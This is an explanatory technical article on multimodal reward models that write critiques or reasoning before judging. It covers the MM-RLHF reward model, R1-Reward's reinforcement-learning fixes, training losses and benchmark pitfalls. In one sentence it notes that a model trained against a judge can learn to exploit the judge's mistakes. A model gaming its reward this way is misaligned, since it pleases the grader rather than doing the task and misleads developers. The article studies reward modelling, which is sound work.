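# Multimodal Reward Models That Write Critiques or Reasoning Before a Verdict

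## What a multimodal reward model outputs, and how it is trained and tested

A reward model judges the outputs of other models. It takes a prompt and one or more responses and returns a score or a choice that should match what people would prefer. In a multimodal reward model, the prompt may include a photograph, chart or video clip, or the responses may be generated images. Developers usually start with a multimodal model, which is a language model that also accepts images or video, and train it further to tell good responses from bad ones. Some reward models return only a score or a choice, while others write an assessment first.

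*VideoRewardBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three uses for a reward model's judgments. In training, the model can filter synthetic data, pick out better and worse responses for another model to learn from, or supply the reward in reinforcement learning. At inference time, it can choose the best of several sampled answers, and in evaluation it can stand in for human graders. A simple rule can replace the reward model where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, but no such rule exists for open-ended or safety-related questions.

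Choosing among a model's sampled answers can raise its accuracy considerably. In *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) had LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a small open model, write eight answers to each question in MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions about images. The model's accuracy was 35.7% unaided and 52.5% when OpenAI's GPT-4o picked one of the eight.

Most training and testing of reward models relies on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better response. The label may come from human annotators, a stronger model or a known correct answer. The better response may be the only right one, or it may be the one people prefer when both are right or both are wrong. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) separates these two kinds of pairs.

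### Four designs and one chart

In an invented example, a bar chart shows a shop's sales over four quarters as 40, 55, 70 and 60 units. The question is how far the best quarter exceeded the one before it. Response 1 reads: "Q3 was best, with 70 units, 15 more than Q2." Response 2 is longer and smoother: "Sales peaked in Q3 at 70 units, a healthy rise of 10 over the 60 units of Q2, before easing towards the end of the year." Response 2 misreads the Q2 bar, so the label marks Response 1 as better.

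A **scalar reward model** takes the chart, the question and one response, and outputs one number. Its developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small "reward head" that converts the model's internal representation into a score. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) describes a model of this kind. To compare the two responses, the developer runs it twice and gets, say, 1.5 for Response 1 and 0.3 for Response 2. The ranking is right, but the developer can't tell from the scores whether the misread bar affected it, because a model that merely favoured short answers would produce the same order.

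A **direct-verdict judge** keeps the word-predicting layer, takes both responses in one prompt, and outputs only the label of the better one, here "1". The reward model behind ByteDance's Seed-1.5-VL works this way, according to *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a systematic comparison of reward model designs. Developers who want a graded score can use the probability that the model assigns to "1". The judge can favour a response because of its place in the prompt, which is called position bias. The usual precaution is to run the judge again with the responses swapped.

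A **critique-then-score model** scores one response at a time. For Response 2, it might first write this critique: "The answer identifies Q3 correctly, but the Q2 bar stands at 55, not 60, so the rise is 15." A reward head then computes a score, perhaps −0.8, from the chart, the question, the response and the critique. The model repeats both steps for Response 1, and the response with the higher score wins. The main multimodal example is the reward model in *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025).

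A **reasoning judge** takes both responses and writes a reasoning trace, such as "Response 2 puts Q2 at 60. The bar ends halfway between the lines for 50 and 60, so Q2 is about 55 and the rise is 15. That matches Response 1." It then outputs its verdict, "1", as ordinary text. R1-Reward uses this format.

| Design | Responses per run | Text before the verdict | Final output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
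| Scalar reward model | One | None | A number | IXC-2.5-Reward |
| Direct-verdict judge | Both | None | A label | Seed-1.5-VL's reward model |
| Critique-then-score model | One | A critique | A number | MM-RLHF-Reward |
| Reasoning judge | Both | A reasoning trace | A label | R1-Reward |

In the literature, scalar models are also called "discriminative", critique-then-score models "semi-scalar", and any model that states its verdict as text "generative". The number of responses per run can also vary within a design. For example, a generative judge can grade a single response if prompted for a mark out of ten.

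These models generate text from left to right, so a critique can influence the verdict only if it comes first. A judge that answers "1, because the Q2 bar stands at 55" has given a bare verdict and added a justification afterward.

### Learning from pairs: the Bradley-Terry loss

Scalar models learn from preference pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It converts two scores into a probability. If r_w is the score of the preferred response and r_l that of the other, the probability that the first beats the second is σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises

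loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l).

In the chart example the scores are 1.5 and 0.3. The difference is 1.2, the probability σ(1.2) is about 0.77, and the loss is 0.26. If the two scores were swapped, the difference would be −1.2, the probability 0.23 and the loss 1.46. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. Each training step raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's, and the change is larger when the model has the order wrong.

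The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both doesn't change the result, so a score of 1.5 has no fixed meaning by itself, and comparing it with a score for a different question is risky. The scoring half of a critique-then-score model learns from the same loss, but each score also depends on a critique.

### Learning to write: supervised fine-tuning

Critiques and traces need a different kind of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model a finished text and raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) given everything before it. The loss is the sum of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. For a direct-verdict judge, the text is a single label. If the model gives the label "1" a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22.

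Reward models that write critiques or reasoning traces need examples to train on, and a larger model often generates them. These examples may reach the wrong verdict, so rejection sampling keeps only those whose verdict matches the label. A cold start is a first round of supervised training on example traces, before any reinforcement learning. It teaches the model the output format and roughly how to compare responses.

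In supervised training on a 200-token trace, only one token is the verdict. Unless training gives that token extra weight, nearly all of the loss comes from the wording of the rest. The model can therefore learn to imitate its teacher's wording well while its verdicts improve much less.

### Learning from results: clipping and GRPO

In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own traces instead of learning to copy finished text, and a reward determines which traces training makes more likely. For the chart pair, the reward can be 1 if the verdict is "1" and 0 if it is "2".

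The training algorithm turns the reward into an advantage, A, which measures how much better an output scored than the model's usual outputs for that input. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the output, and a negative one lowers it. This is called the policy-gradient method, where the "policy" is the model being trained.

Generating traces is slow, so developers tend to use each batch for several updates. Meanwhile the model drifts away from the version that wrote the batch. To keep track of the drift, the algorithm computes a probability ratio ρ for each token: its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that sampled it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard method, then maximises

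min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A),

where "clip" holds the ratio inside a band, often from 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.30 when the model sampled it and has 0.42 now, so that ρ is 1.4. With an advantage of +1, the formula takes the smaller of 1.4 and 1.2. The capped value no longer changes as ρ grows, so the token stops pulling on the model. With an advantage of −1, the choice is between −1.4 and −1.2, and the formula takes −1.4. Here the cap does nothing. A token from a bad output that has meanwhile become much more probable can produce a penalty of any size, and R1-Reward's changes to the training method start from this kind of instability.

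PPO ordinarily needs a second network to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without one. It samples a group of outputs for the same input and scores each against the others:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If the judge writes eight traces about the chart, with six ending in the correct answer, "1", and two ending in "2", the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct trace then gets an advantage of +0.58, and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. A single wrong trace among n gets an advantage of −√(n−1), which is −2.65 for eight traces and becomes extreme in large groups. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

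This kind of reward depends only on the verdict, so a trace that misreads the Q2 bar but still ends in "1" gets the same reward as one with sound reasoning.

### Test sets and what their scores mean

Test sets for reward models consist of preference pairs with labels that someone has checked. The basic measure is accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model agrees with the label, and random guessing gives 50%. The common image test sets differ a lot in how they choose pairs and count successes.

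VL-RewardBench has 1,250 pairs: 183 on general questions, 749 on hallucination (claims about things the image doesn't show) and 318 on reasoning. For the general and hallucination pairs, Li and colleagues kept only cases that four small multimodal models all misjudged, and verified the labels by hand. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of those four models, scores 28.3% overall, far below chance, because its own errors helped determine which pairs were kept. On randomly drawn pairs with the same mix of tasks, Google's Gemini models scored above 95%. Each judge compares a pair five times, with the responses in random order, and the majority verdict counts.

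Results on this set are reported as overall accuracy or macro accuracy. Overall accuracy counts every pair equally, so hallucination pairs make up 60% of it. Macro accuracy is the plain average of the three category accuracies, and Li and colleagues recommend it because the categories are so uneven in size. GPT-4o scored 49.1% on general pairs, 67.6% on hallucination pairs and 70.5% on reasoning pairs, for a macro accuracy of 62.4% and an overall accuracy of 65.8%. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* reports the same overall accuracy for its scalar model, but a macro accuracy of 70.0%. Because the gap between two judges can range from zero to almost eight points depending on the measure, a comparison is of little use unless it names the measure.

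Multimodal RewardBench is broader, with 5,211 triplets (a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one) in six areas: general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short visual questions. For knowledge and mathematics, Yasunaga and colleagues sampled ten answers from one model and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, so that differences in style between models would not affect the comparison. Experts then read the reasoning in the correct answers, and about 40% of the examples were removed because that reasoning was flawed. The public release has only 4,711 triplets because the licence of one source, a collection of hateful memes, excluded its 500 items. Accordingly, the results table in Zhang and colleagues' BaseReward study has a column for bias but none for toxicity. Overall scores from different papers may therefore cover different items.

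MM-RLHF-RewardBench is much smaller, with 170 pairs. Zhang and colleagues built it from ten examples in each category of their MM-RLHF dataset, each with several ranked responses. Acc is the share of pairs a judge orders correctly, and Acc+ is the share of prompts for which it orders every pair correctly. If annotators rank three responses to the chart question, they create three pairs. A judge that gets two of them right scores two thirds on Acc and zero on Acc+ for that question.

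Small differences on this test set deserve little weight. With 170 pairs and an accuracy of 85%, sampling error alone is about five points either way, and more after accounting for pairs that share a prompt. Acc+ is calculated over only about fifty prompts across five categories, so a single prompt changes the score by about two points. The test may also favor the MM-RLHF reward model, since its examples come from the same collection used to train that model.

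*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), the newest of the four, also covers generated images. It contains 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: making an image from text, editing images, producing mixed sequences of text and images, and reasoning with the help of images. It excludes pairs on which nine existing judges almost all agreed. Every judge sees each pair in both orders and both verdicts count, so a judge that always picks the first response scores 50%. Human annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, while the best judge in the original tests, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 75% to 80%. On the reasoning task, the judges also strongly preferred responses that contained images. Their accuracy was 28 to 49 points higher when the annotators' choice had images and the rejected response had only text than in the reverse case.

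*RubricRM* (2026), which trains reward models for image generation and editing, reports results on the set's tasks for both. It also uses an older test set, GenAI-Bench, in which some items had mismatched images or wrong preferences. Three experts therefore relabelled the pairs and kept only those on which all three agreed with the original label. For video, Zhang and colleagues' VideoRewardBench has 1,563 pairs.

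Li and colleagues compared six judges' scores on VL-RewardBench with the gains those judges produced when choosing among eight answers to MMMU-Pro questions. The correlation was 0.95 for one answering model and 0.91 for another. This suggests that a judge with a higher score is a more useful reward model, but six judges is a small sample. Choosing among finished answers is also an easier test than serving as the reward throughout training, where the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. All four image test sets grade only the final choice, so a correct verdict gets full credit even if the critique before it is false. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) mentions one exception outside these four, VLRMBench, which includes error-analysis tasks.

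### From text-only critics to trained reasoning

The idea of putting a critique before the score comes from reward models for text. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), a separate language model wrote the critiques and the reward model read them along with the response. Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised all five reported test scores for a reward model with 7 billion parameters, while critiques from the much weaker LLaMA2-7B-Chat lowered three of them.

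Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, had the reward model write the critique itself. They first fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on critiques written by a much larger model. The tuned model then wrote its own critiques of the same responses to replace the larger model's. They trained a reward head on these new critiques with the Bradley-Terry loss, and added a weighted critique-writing loss so that the model would not lose that skill. On RewardBench, a text-only test set, accuracy rose over a scalar model by 4.65 points for the 8-billion-parameter version and 5.84 points for the 70-billion-parameter version.

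The reward head has to be trained on the model's own critiques instead of the teacher's, because in use it reads only the model's own. A head trained on the teacher's critiques does worse, even though those critiques are better. When the two models picked the best of 16 answers, training on the teacher's critiques lowered their win rates by 3.31 and 1.56 points. Their advantage over scalar models in this practical task was 1.84 and 0.89 points, smaller than on RewardBench.

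A strong teacher model isn't always available, especially to those training the strongest model. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model without one. The model wrote several critiques of each response, each with a score from 1 to 10, and they kept a pair of responses only if the preferred one had the higher average score. Training began with critique writing and shifted towards scoring near the end, because reward heads overfit quickly. Accuracy was 3.7% to 7.3% higher than that of standard reward models and prompted judges.

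*LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in October 2024, is the early landmark for images. It fine-tuned open multimodal models on about 113,000 judging examples covering 46,000 images. In about 73,000 of these, the task is to score one response, and GPT-4o supplied both the score and the reasons. In the other 40,000, the task is to compare two responses. The preference was mostly known already, and GPT-4o wrote only the reasons. One example uses an image of a small train in a park. The critic ranks a caption with four red cars above one with six, because four is the correct count. When it scores the four-car caption alone, it writes that the train seems to be standing still and gives 85 out of 100.

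In the single-response example, the reasons come before the score. When comparing responses, LLaVA-Critic states its preference before explaining it, because the comparison data follow that order.

In 2025, the MM-RLHF reward model brought critique-then-score to images and video. Several projects that year, including R1-Reward and UnifiedReward-Think, used reinforcement learning to train judges to reason before giving a verdict. For LLaVA-Critic-R1, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) took the kind of data used for LLaVA-Critic, recast the preference labels as answers that a program can check, and trained a multimodal model on them by reinforcement learning.

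## A critique first, then a score: the MM-RLHF reward model

The MM-RLHF reward model applies the critique-then-score design to images and video. Ankner and colleagues trained their text model on critiques by a much larger language model, whereas Zhang and colleagues started from a more unusual source, reasons that people had written. Their dataset of about 120,000 preference pairs took more than 50 annotators two months, and the annotators explained their scores as they went. A scalar reward model would not use those explanations because it learns only from the labels.

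For each question, the annotators saw answers from several strong models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They graded each answer for faithfulness to the image, helpfulness and ethics, gave brief reasons, and ranked the answers. If all the answers were equally poor, they wrote a correct one. If all were equally good, they made a worse version by adding a deliberate error.

### Two heads on one model

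The reward model starts from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an open multimodal model with 7 billion parameters. It keeps the layer that predicts the next word, now called the critique head, and adds a scoring head that outputs a single number.

In the chart example, the critique head produces a critique of Response 2 that identifies the misread Q2 bar. The scoring head then computes a score of −0.8 from the chart, question, response and critique. A separate run on Response 1 might produce an approving critique and a score of 1.6, so Response 1 would rank higher by 2.4 points.

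The model scores each response separately, so four responses need only four runs, and the scores always form a consistent ranking. Position bias can't arise because no prompt contains two responses. However, the model can't compare responses when it writes a critique. If two answers are correct but one is slightly more complete, the model has to detect what the other leaves out without seeing the fuller version.

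The scoring head has access to the image and the response as well as the critique, and nothing in the training penalises a harsh critique followed by a high score, so the critique doesn't determine the score. Zhang and colleagues argue that the critique makes the reward easier to interpret. It can help a developer spot a misread bar in a chart, but it doesn't prove that the misreading caused the low score.

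### Training both heads together

Let x stand for the prompt with its image, y for a response and c for a critique of that response. The critique head learns by supervised fine-tuning on reference critiques, which derive from the annotators' notes:

critique loss = −Σ log π(c_t | c_<t, x, y).

Here c_t is the t-th token of the critique, c_<t is everything before it, and π is the probability the model assigns to c_t. The dataset has notes on both preferred and rejected responses, so the model is trained to describe good answers as well as bad ones.

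The scoring head learns from the Bradley-Terry loss, with the critique as an extra input:

scoring loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w, c_w) − r(x, y_l, c_l)).

The subscripts w and l mark the preferred response and the other one, each with its own critique. With the chart scores of 1.6 and −0.8, σ(2.4) is about 0.92 and the loss is 0.09. Training minimises the plain sum:

total loss = critique loss + scoring loss.

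When the two terms are added, the critique loss can be much larger than the scoring loss. If a critique has 60 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the critique loss is about 42, compared with 0.09 for the scoring loss. Training code often averages the token losses instead of summing them, which would reduce the 42 to 0.69. Ankner and colleagues searched for a good weight for the critique term, whereas the MM-RLHF formula gives both terms a weight of one.

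### The mismatch that teacher forcing creates

During training, the critiques c_w and c_l in the scoring loss are the reference critiques, not the model's own. Zhang and colleagues use this technique, called teacher forcing, because the model's critiques are poor early in training and would feed noise to the scoring head. Once the model is in use, there are no reference critiques, so the scoring head uses the critique head's output.

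In the chart example, the reference critique of Response 2 always mentions the misread bar. The scoring head can therefore reach a low loss by learning that fault-finding text goes with a low score, without checking the chart. In use, the critique head might also misread the bar and write that both figures match the chart and that the answer adds helpful context. Because the scoring head was not trained on false critiques, it might then give Response 2 a score of 2.0, above the 1.6 for Response 1, and the wrong response would win. A false critique can do more harm than no critique. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, critiques from the weakest critic gave worse results than no critiques on three of five text tests.

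Ankner and colleagues measured the effect of the mismatch in text-only reward models. Training the scoring head on the larger model's critiques, rather than the model's own, lowered average accuracy on RewardBench by 5.60 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.03 points for the 70-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, this loss is bigger than the 4.65 points that critiques had gained over a scalar reward model, so the mismatched version scored about a point lower than the scalar model, which writes no critiques.

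The MM-RLHF reward model is close in size to the smaller of those two. Its developers describe no later stage in which the scoring head trains on the model's own critiques, and their ablation doesn't test the effect of adding one. The penalty could be larger or smaller for images and video than for text. Fixing it would take fairly little extra work, since the trained critique head could generate new critiques for the training set and the scoring head could train on those.

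### Expanding the annotators' notes

The annotators' notes were accurate but short, and sometimes conversational. A note on Response 2 might read "Q2 wrong, otherwise fine." A model trained on such notes learns to write equally short critiques, which give the scoring head little information. Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o expand each note with more detail and smoother wording, and trained the critique head on the expanded versions.

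In their prompt, the researchers give GPT-4o the question, the answer and the annotator's comment. They instruct it to keep the strengths and weaknesses listed in the comment, make the text more professional and rigorous, and avoid speculation. They also forbid it to answer the question. If GPT-4o worked out the sales figures itself, it could misread the bar and write its mistake into the reference critique.

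The MM-RLHF researchers had reason to trust GPT-4o with the wording but not with judging the answers. When they asked it to rank answers by the annotators' criteria, it sometimes missed flaws that people caught. For example, one geometry question asks for a side length but doesn't give enough information to find it. Models acting as annotators tend to favour answers that offer a solution anyway, while the human annotators pointed out that the question can't be solved.

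Still, these rules are only instructions, and the request for more detail is in tension with the ban on new content. For example, the note "Q2 wrong" doesn't include the correct value, so an expansion that supplies one adds new content.

### What the critiques added

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the critiques help on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, their own set of 170 pairs. They trained one version without the critique task, which makes it a scalar reward model. A second version learned to write critiques from the original human reasons, and the finished model learned from expanded versions of those reasons. In another test, the model received the annotators' critiques at inference instead of writing its own.

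Each cell below gives Acc (counted by pair) followed by Acc+ (counted by whole prompt). The column headings show the numbers of pairs and prompts consistent with the published scores.

| Version | Multiple choice (42, 10) | Long answers (37, 10) | Short answers (34, 10) | Safety (32, 6) | Video (25, 10) | Overall (170, 46) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.60 | 0.69 / 0.33 | 0.70 / 0.60 | 0.75 / 0.50 |
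| Human reasons | 0.83 / 0.70 | 0.92 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.40 | 0.69 / 0.17 | 0.80 / 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.57 |
| Expanded reasons | 0.93 / 0.70 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.50 | 0.66 / 0.17 | 0.92 / 0.80 | 0.85 / 0.67 |
| Reference critiques at inference | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.69 / 0.17 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.93 / 0.87 |

The finished model beats the version without critiques by 10 points on Acc and 17 points on Acc+. The original human reasons accounted for only 4 and 7 of those points, so more than half of the gain came after GPT-4o expanded them.

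The video scores for the version without critiques are probably a misprint. No whole number of correct pairs out of 25 gives 0.70, and an Acc+ of 0.60 would make the overall Acc+ 26 of 46 prompts, or 0.57, but the table lists 0.50. The overall scores imply that the video scores should be roughly 0.60 for pairs and 0.30 for Acc+. If the printed video scores were right, the human reasons would have added nothing to Acc+, and the finished model's lead would shrink from eight prompts to five.

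With the corrected video scores, nearly all of the improvement comes from long answers and video. The finished model orders all 37 long-answer pairs correctly, up from 26, and 23 of the 25 video pairs, up from about 15. It gains one pair in multiple choice but loses three in short answers and one in safety. On Acc+, it does worse by one prompt in each of these three categories. The model probably improves on long answers because they make many separate claims, which a critique can go through one by one.

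The comparison also changes two things at once. The versions with critiques write text before scoring, and they were also trained on human-written reasons that the scalar version was not. That training could improve the network even if it wrote no critique before scoring. The ablation does not include a model trained on critiques that scores responses without them, which would help separate the two effects.

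### Supplying the reference critiques

When the annotators' critiques replaced the model's own, Acc rose from 0.85 to 0.93 and Acc+ from 0.67 to 0.87. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the quality of the critique is pivotal. The result shows that accurate critiques can improve the scoring head's judgments, but it overestimates what a better critique writer could achieve.

A reference critique contains the annotator's judgment. The annotator who noted that Response 2 misreads a bar also ranked it below Response 1, and the test uses that ranking as its label. With the note in its input, the scoring head only has to tell praise from blame rather than judge the answer itself. The annotators could also see the other answers as they wrote, so their notes may contain comparisons that a model reading one response could not make. A fairer test would use critiques from new annotators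 who saw one response at a time and no rankings.

The result is more useful for locating faults. On short answers, the finished model gets 24 of 34 pairs right with its own critiques and all 34 with the annotators' critiques. The scoring head therefore works well on these pairs when the critiques are good, and the errors come from the critique head. A short answer often depends on a single visual detail, and if the critique gets that detail wrong, there is little else to correct the score. Zhang and colleagues also froze the vision encoder, which converts images into a form the language model can use, during training, so learning to write critiques could not improve it.

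On safety, even with the annotators' critiques, the model orders only 22 of 32 pairs correctly and gets just one of six prompts fully right, the same results as after training on the short human reasons. In all other categories combined, it gets 136 of 138 pairs right with the annotators' critiques. Writing better critiques is therefore unlikely to help much with safety. Perhaps the scoring head hasn't learned how to weigh safety, since only about 2,000 of the dataset's 30,000 questions concern it. Or perhaps the annotators' critiques don't make clear which response they preferred, as could happen when both responses refuse a harmful request.

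These tests measure the quality of the critiques only through the scores they lead to. *EnGRICH* (2026), which later used human critiques to train generative reward models, includes a more direct check. A language model splits each generated critique into single claims without seeing the human critiques or the correct choice, and the claims are then compared by meaning. A similar check could show whether the MM-RLHF model's critiques of short answers make false claims or only overlook mistakes. Sampling several critiques and averaging their scores did not solve the problem, because an occasional inaccurate critique skewed the average.

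### A small home test and a harder outside one

The 17-point gain in Acc+ amounts to eight prompts out of 46. With the corrected video scores, the finished model gains at least eleven prompts over the version without critiques (six in long answers and five in video) and loses at least three. If critiques made no difference, each of those 14 prompts would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least as uneven as eleven to three, in either direction, would happen about 6% of the time. The evidence is weaker if more prompts changed in both directions and cancelled out within a category. The 7-point gain from the original human reasons is only three prompts, which could easily be chance.

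Zhang and colleagues also ran their ablations on one fifth of the data to save computing time. The gap between versions might differ on the full dataset, since a scalar reward model may need more pairs to learn what the human reasons state explicitly.

The test examples come from the same dataset as the training data, so they share its question types, answering models and annotation rules, and a reward model can learn regularities that hold only in that dataset. This may help explain why the version without critiques, though a small model, nearly matches GPT-4o on this test (0.75 and 0.50, against 0.74 and 0.50).

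On VL-RewardBench, whose pairs come from other sources, the finished model does much less well. The comparison needs care, because the original results table mixes two measures. Its "average" column gives macro accuracy for most of the other models but 50.15% for MM-RLHF-Reward, which is that model's overall accuracy, or close to it. (Weighting its three category scores by their number of pairs gives 51.5%.) Its macro accuracy is 51.01%. Figures from Li and colleagues make it possible to compare the models on both measures:

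| Model | Overall accuracy | Macro accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B (the starting model) | 29.6% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 39.5% | 43.0% |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 50.15% | 51.01% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 56.2% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 62.4% |

The 7-billion-parameter reward model beats the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B on both measures, as Zhang and colleagues report. They also write that it outperforms Llama-3.2-90B and matches or exceeds GPT-4o on both test sets, but neither claim holds on VL-RewardBench. The model trails GPT-4o there by 11 points in macro accuracy and by almost 16 in overall accuracy.

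Random guessing would score about 50%, but small models had misjudged most of these pairs, and one of those models was from the same family as LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Against that low starting point, the reward model improved from 20.1% to 50.45% on hallucination pairs and from 32.2% to 45.04% on general pairs. On reasoning pairs it barely improved, from 57.1% to 57.55%.

LLaVA-Critic was built from the same starting model. On MM-RLHF-RewardBench, the version that scores one response at a time reaches an Acc of 0.45, 40 points below the MM-RLHF model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it has overfitted to conversations and everyday photographs. On VL-RewardBench, however, Li and colleagues measured 52.9% for that version of LLaVA-Critic, slightly above either figure for the MM-RLHF model. They counted only pairs for which they could extract its scores, so the comparison is loose. Even so, most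 of the 40-point lead seems to depend on using the MM-RLHF model's own benchmark. The problem may lie more in the data than in the design, since a later version with a newer starting model and a broader mix of training pairs reached about 61% overall on VL-RewardBench.

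## Training a judge to reason by reinforcement learning: R1-Reward

*R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a reasoning judge with 7 billion parameters, the same size as the MM-RLHF model. Unlike the MM-RLHF model's critique, the judge's text includes a verdict, so it doesn't need a scoring head. Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, but had to change the standard method in three places before the training worked. Yi-Fan Zhang is the first author of both papers, and about half of R1-Reward's roughly 200,000 training pairs come from the MM-RLHF dataset.

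### A verdict that a program can check

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every output the model writes during training. A program can supply that reward for judgments, though not for open-ended answers. The chart question may have many acceptable answers, but the pair of answers has one label, and a program can compare the judge's choice with it.

The R1-Reward prompt requires a thorough side-by-side comparison inside one pair of tags, then the number of the better response inside another, with no ties allowed. Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the responses so that "1" and "2" are each correct half the time. This discourages position bias, although the reward does not depend on whether the verdict stays the same when the two responses are swapped.

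Half of the data comes from MM-RLHF, whose pairs have human rankings. The rest comes from four other datasets, including RLAIF-V, whose preference labels come from AI feedback. A verdict on an RLAIF-V pair therefore counts as "correct" when it matches another model's preference.

In one published trace, the model compares two responses to a question about a table of how often the members of a science club visited the zoo last year. The question is how many members went fewer than two times. Fourteen never went and five went once, so the answer is 19. The model first counts only the members who never went, then writes "Wait, re-reading the question" and corrects the count to 19. It checks each response, finds that both give 19, and picks the second because that response explains its steps in more detail. Zhang and colleagues present such corrections as an "aha moment" that the model learned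 by itself. The cold start may partly explain them, since it had already shown the model many finished comparisons.

### A cold start, then the pairs GPT-4o found hard

Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning gave poor and unstable results when it started directly from a general multimodal model. They therefore began with a cold start. They gave GPT-4o the judging prompt for every pair and up to three attempts to reach the labelled verdict. They then trained the starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on GPT-4o's traces for one pass through the data.

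The researchers also used the number of attempts to measure difficulty. For the reinforcement learning stage, they kept only the pairs on which GPT-4o needed at least two attempts or failed all three. They ran GPT-4o at temperature 0, where a model nearly always repeats its first output, so the count probably does little more than separate the pairs GPT-4o got right from those it got wrong.

In the first stage, the cold start, a small model learns to copy GPT-4o's traces. It can learn to judge about as well as GPT-4o this way, but it can't learn how to judge the pairs that GPT-4o gets wrong. In the second stage, the reward comes from the label, so the model can learn from those pairs. The scores on VL-RewardBench fit this explanation. The model's overall accuracy was 64.80% after the cold start alone, close to GPT-4o's 65.8%, and rose to 71.92% after reinforcement learning.

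Selecting pairs this way can raise the share of wrong labels, because GPT-4o may disagree with a label either when the pair is hard or when the label is wrong. If 50 labels in 1,000 are wrong and GPT-4o picks the truly better response 75% of the time, it will disagree with about 238 of the 950 correct labels and about 38 of the 50 wrong ones. Wrong labels then make up almost 14% of the pairs that look hard, up from 5% in the full set. The reinforcement learning stage goes through these pairs five times, and each time it rewards the model for agreeing with the wrong labels.

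### A probability ratio of 20,000

For the second stage, Zhang and colleagues started from Reinforce++, a variant of PPO. Like GRPO, it needs no second network, but it compares each output with the whole batch rather than only with other outputs for the same pair.

The first problem was the probability ratio ρ, which measures how far the model has drifted from the version that generated the batch. Training code stores log-probabilities, so it computes ρ by subtracting the old log-probability from the new one and taking the exponential of the difference. In the paper's example, a token's log-probability was −10 when the model sampled it and is now −0.1, so its probability has risen from about 0.00005 to 0.90. The difference in log-probability is 9.9, so ρ is e^9.9, or about 19,930.

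If the token belongs to a bad output with an advantage of −1, it adds 19,930 to the loss, while a token whose probability has barely changed adds about 1. PPO's clipping doesn't cap this penalty when the advantage is negative and the ratio is high. An even larger gap can make the exponential overflow and crash the run.

Gaps this large result partly from the training setup. Zhang and colleagues initially gave zero weight to the usual penalty for drifting from the starting point, and making several updates from each batch widens the gap further.

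R1-Reward's fix, called pre-clip, clamps the log difference between log 0.001 and log 1,000 (about ±6.9) before taking the exponential, so the ratio can't exceed 1,000. The token in the example then adds 1,000 to the loss instead of 19,930. In the published code, small changes to the model don't alter a clamped value, so its gradient is zero and the token has no influence on the update.

The clamp doesn't reduce the influence of tokens just inside the limit. Another token in the same example has a gap of 4.9 and an advantage of −0.5. The clamp leaves its ratio at 134 and its loss at 67.1. Its gradient therefore gets 134 times the weight of one from a token with the same advantage whose probability hasn't changed.

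An older, much stricter fix caps the penalty for a bad output at a fixed multiple of its advantage. *S³-R1* (2026), which trains language models to look up information in several steps, still uses it. With a multiple of three, the two tokens would add 3 and 1.5 to the loss. Zhang and colleagues compared their clamp with no clamp, but not with this cap, so their results don't show which of the two works better for a judge.

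### Discarding the lone error

The second numerical problem arises late in training, when most verdicts are right. Like GRPO, Reinforce++ divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which becomes very small when nearly all of them are the same. Zhang and colleagues describe an extreme case in which 255 verdicts in a batch are right and one is wrong. The standard deviation is then about 0.06, so each right verdict gets an advantage of +0.06 and the wrong one gets nearly −16. Each token in the wrong verdict's trace counts about 255 times as much as a token in any other trace, before the probability ratio multiplies it further.

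An advantage filter fixes this with the three-sigma rule, a common test for outliers. The filter sets any advantage more than three standard deviations from the mean to zero. In the extreme case, the 255 right verdicts keep their small advantages and the wrong one has no effect.

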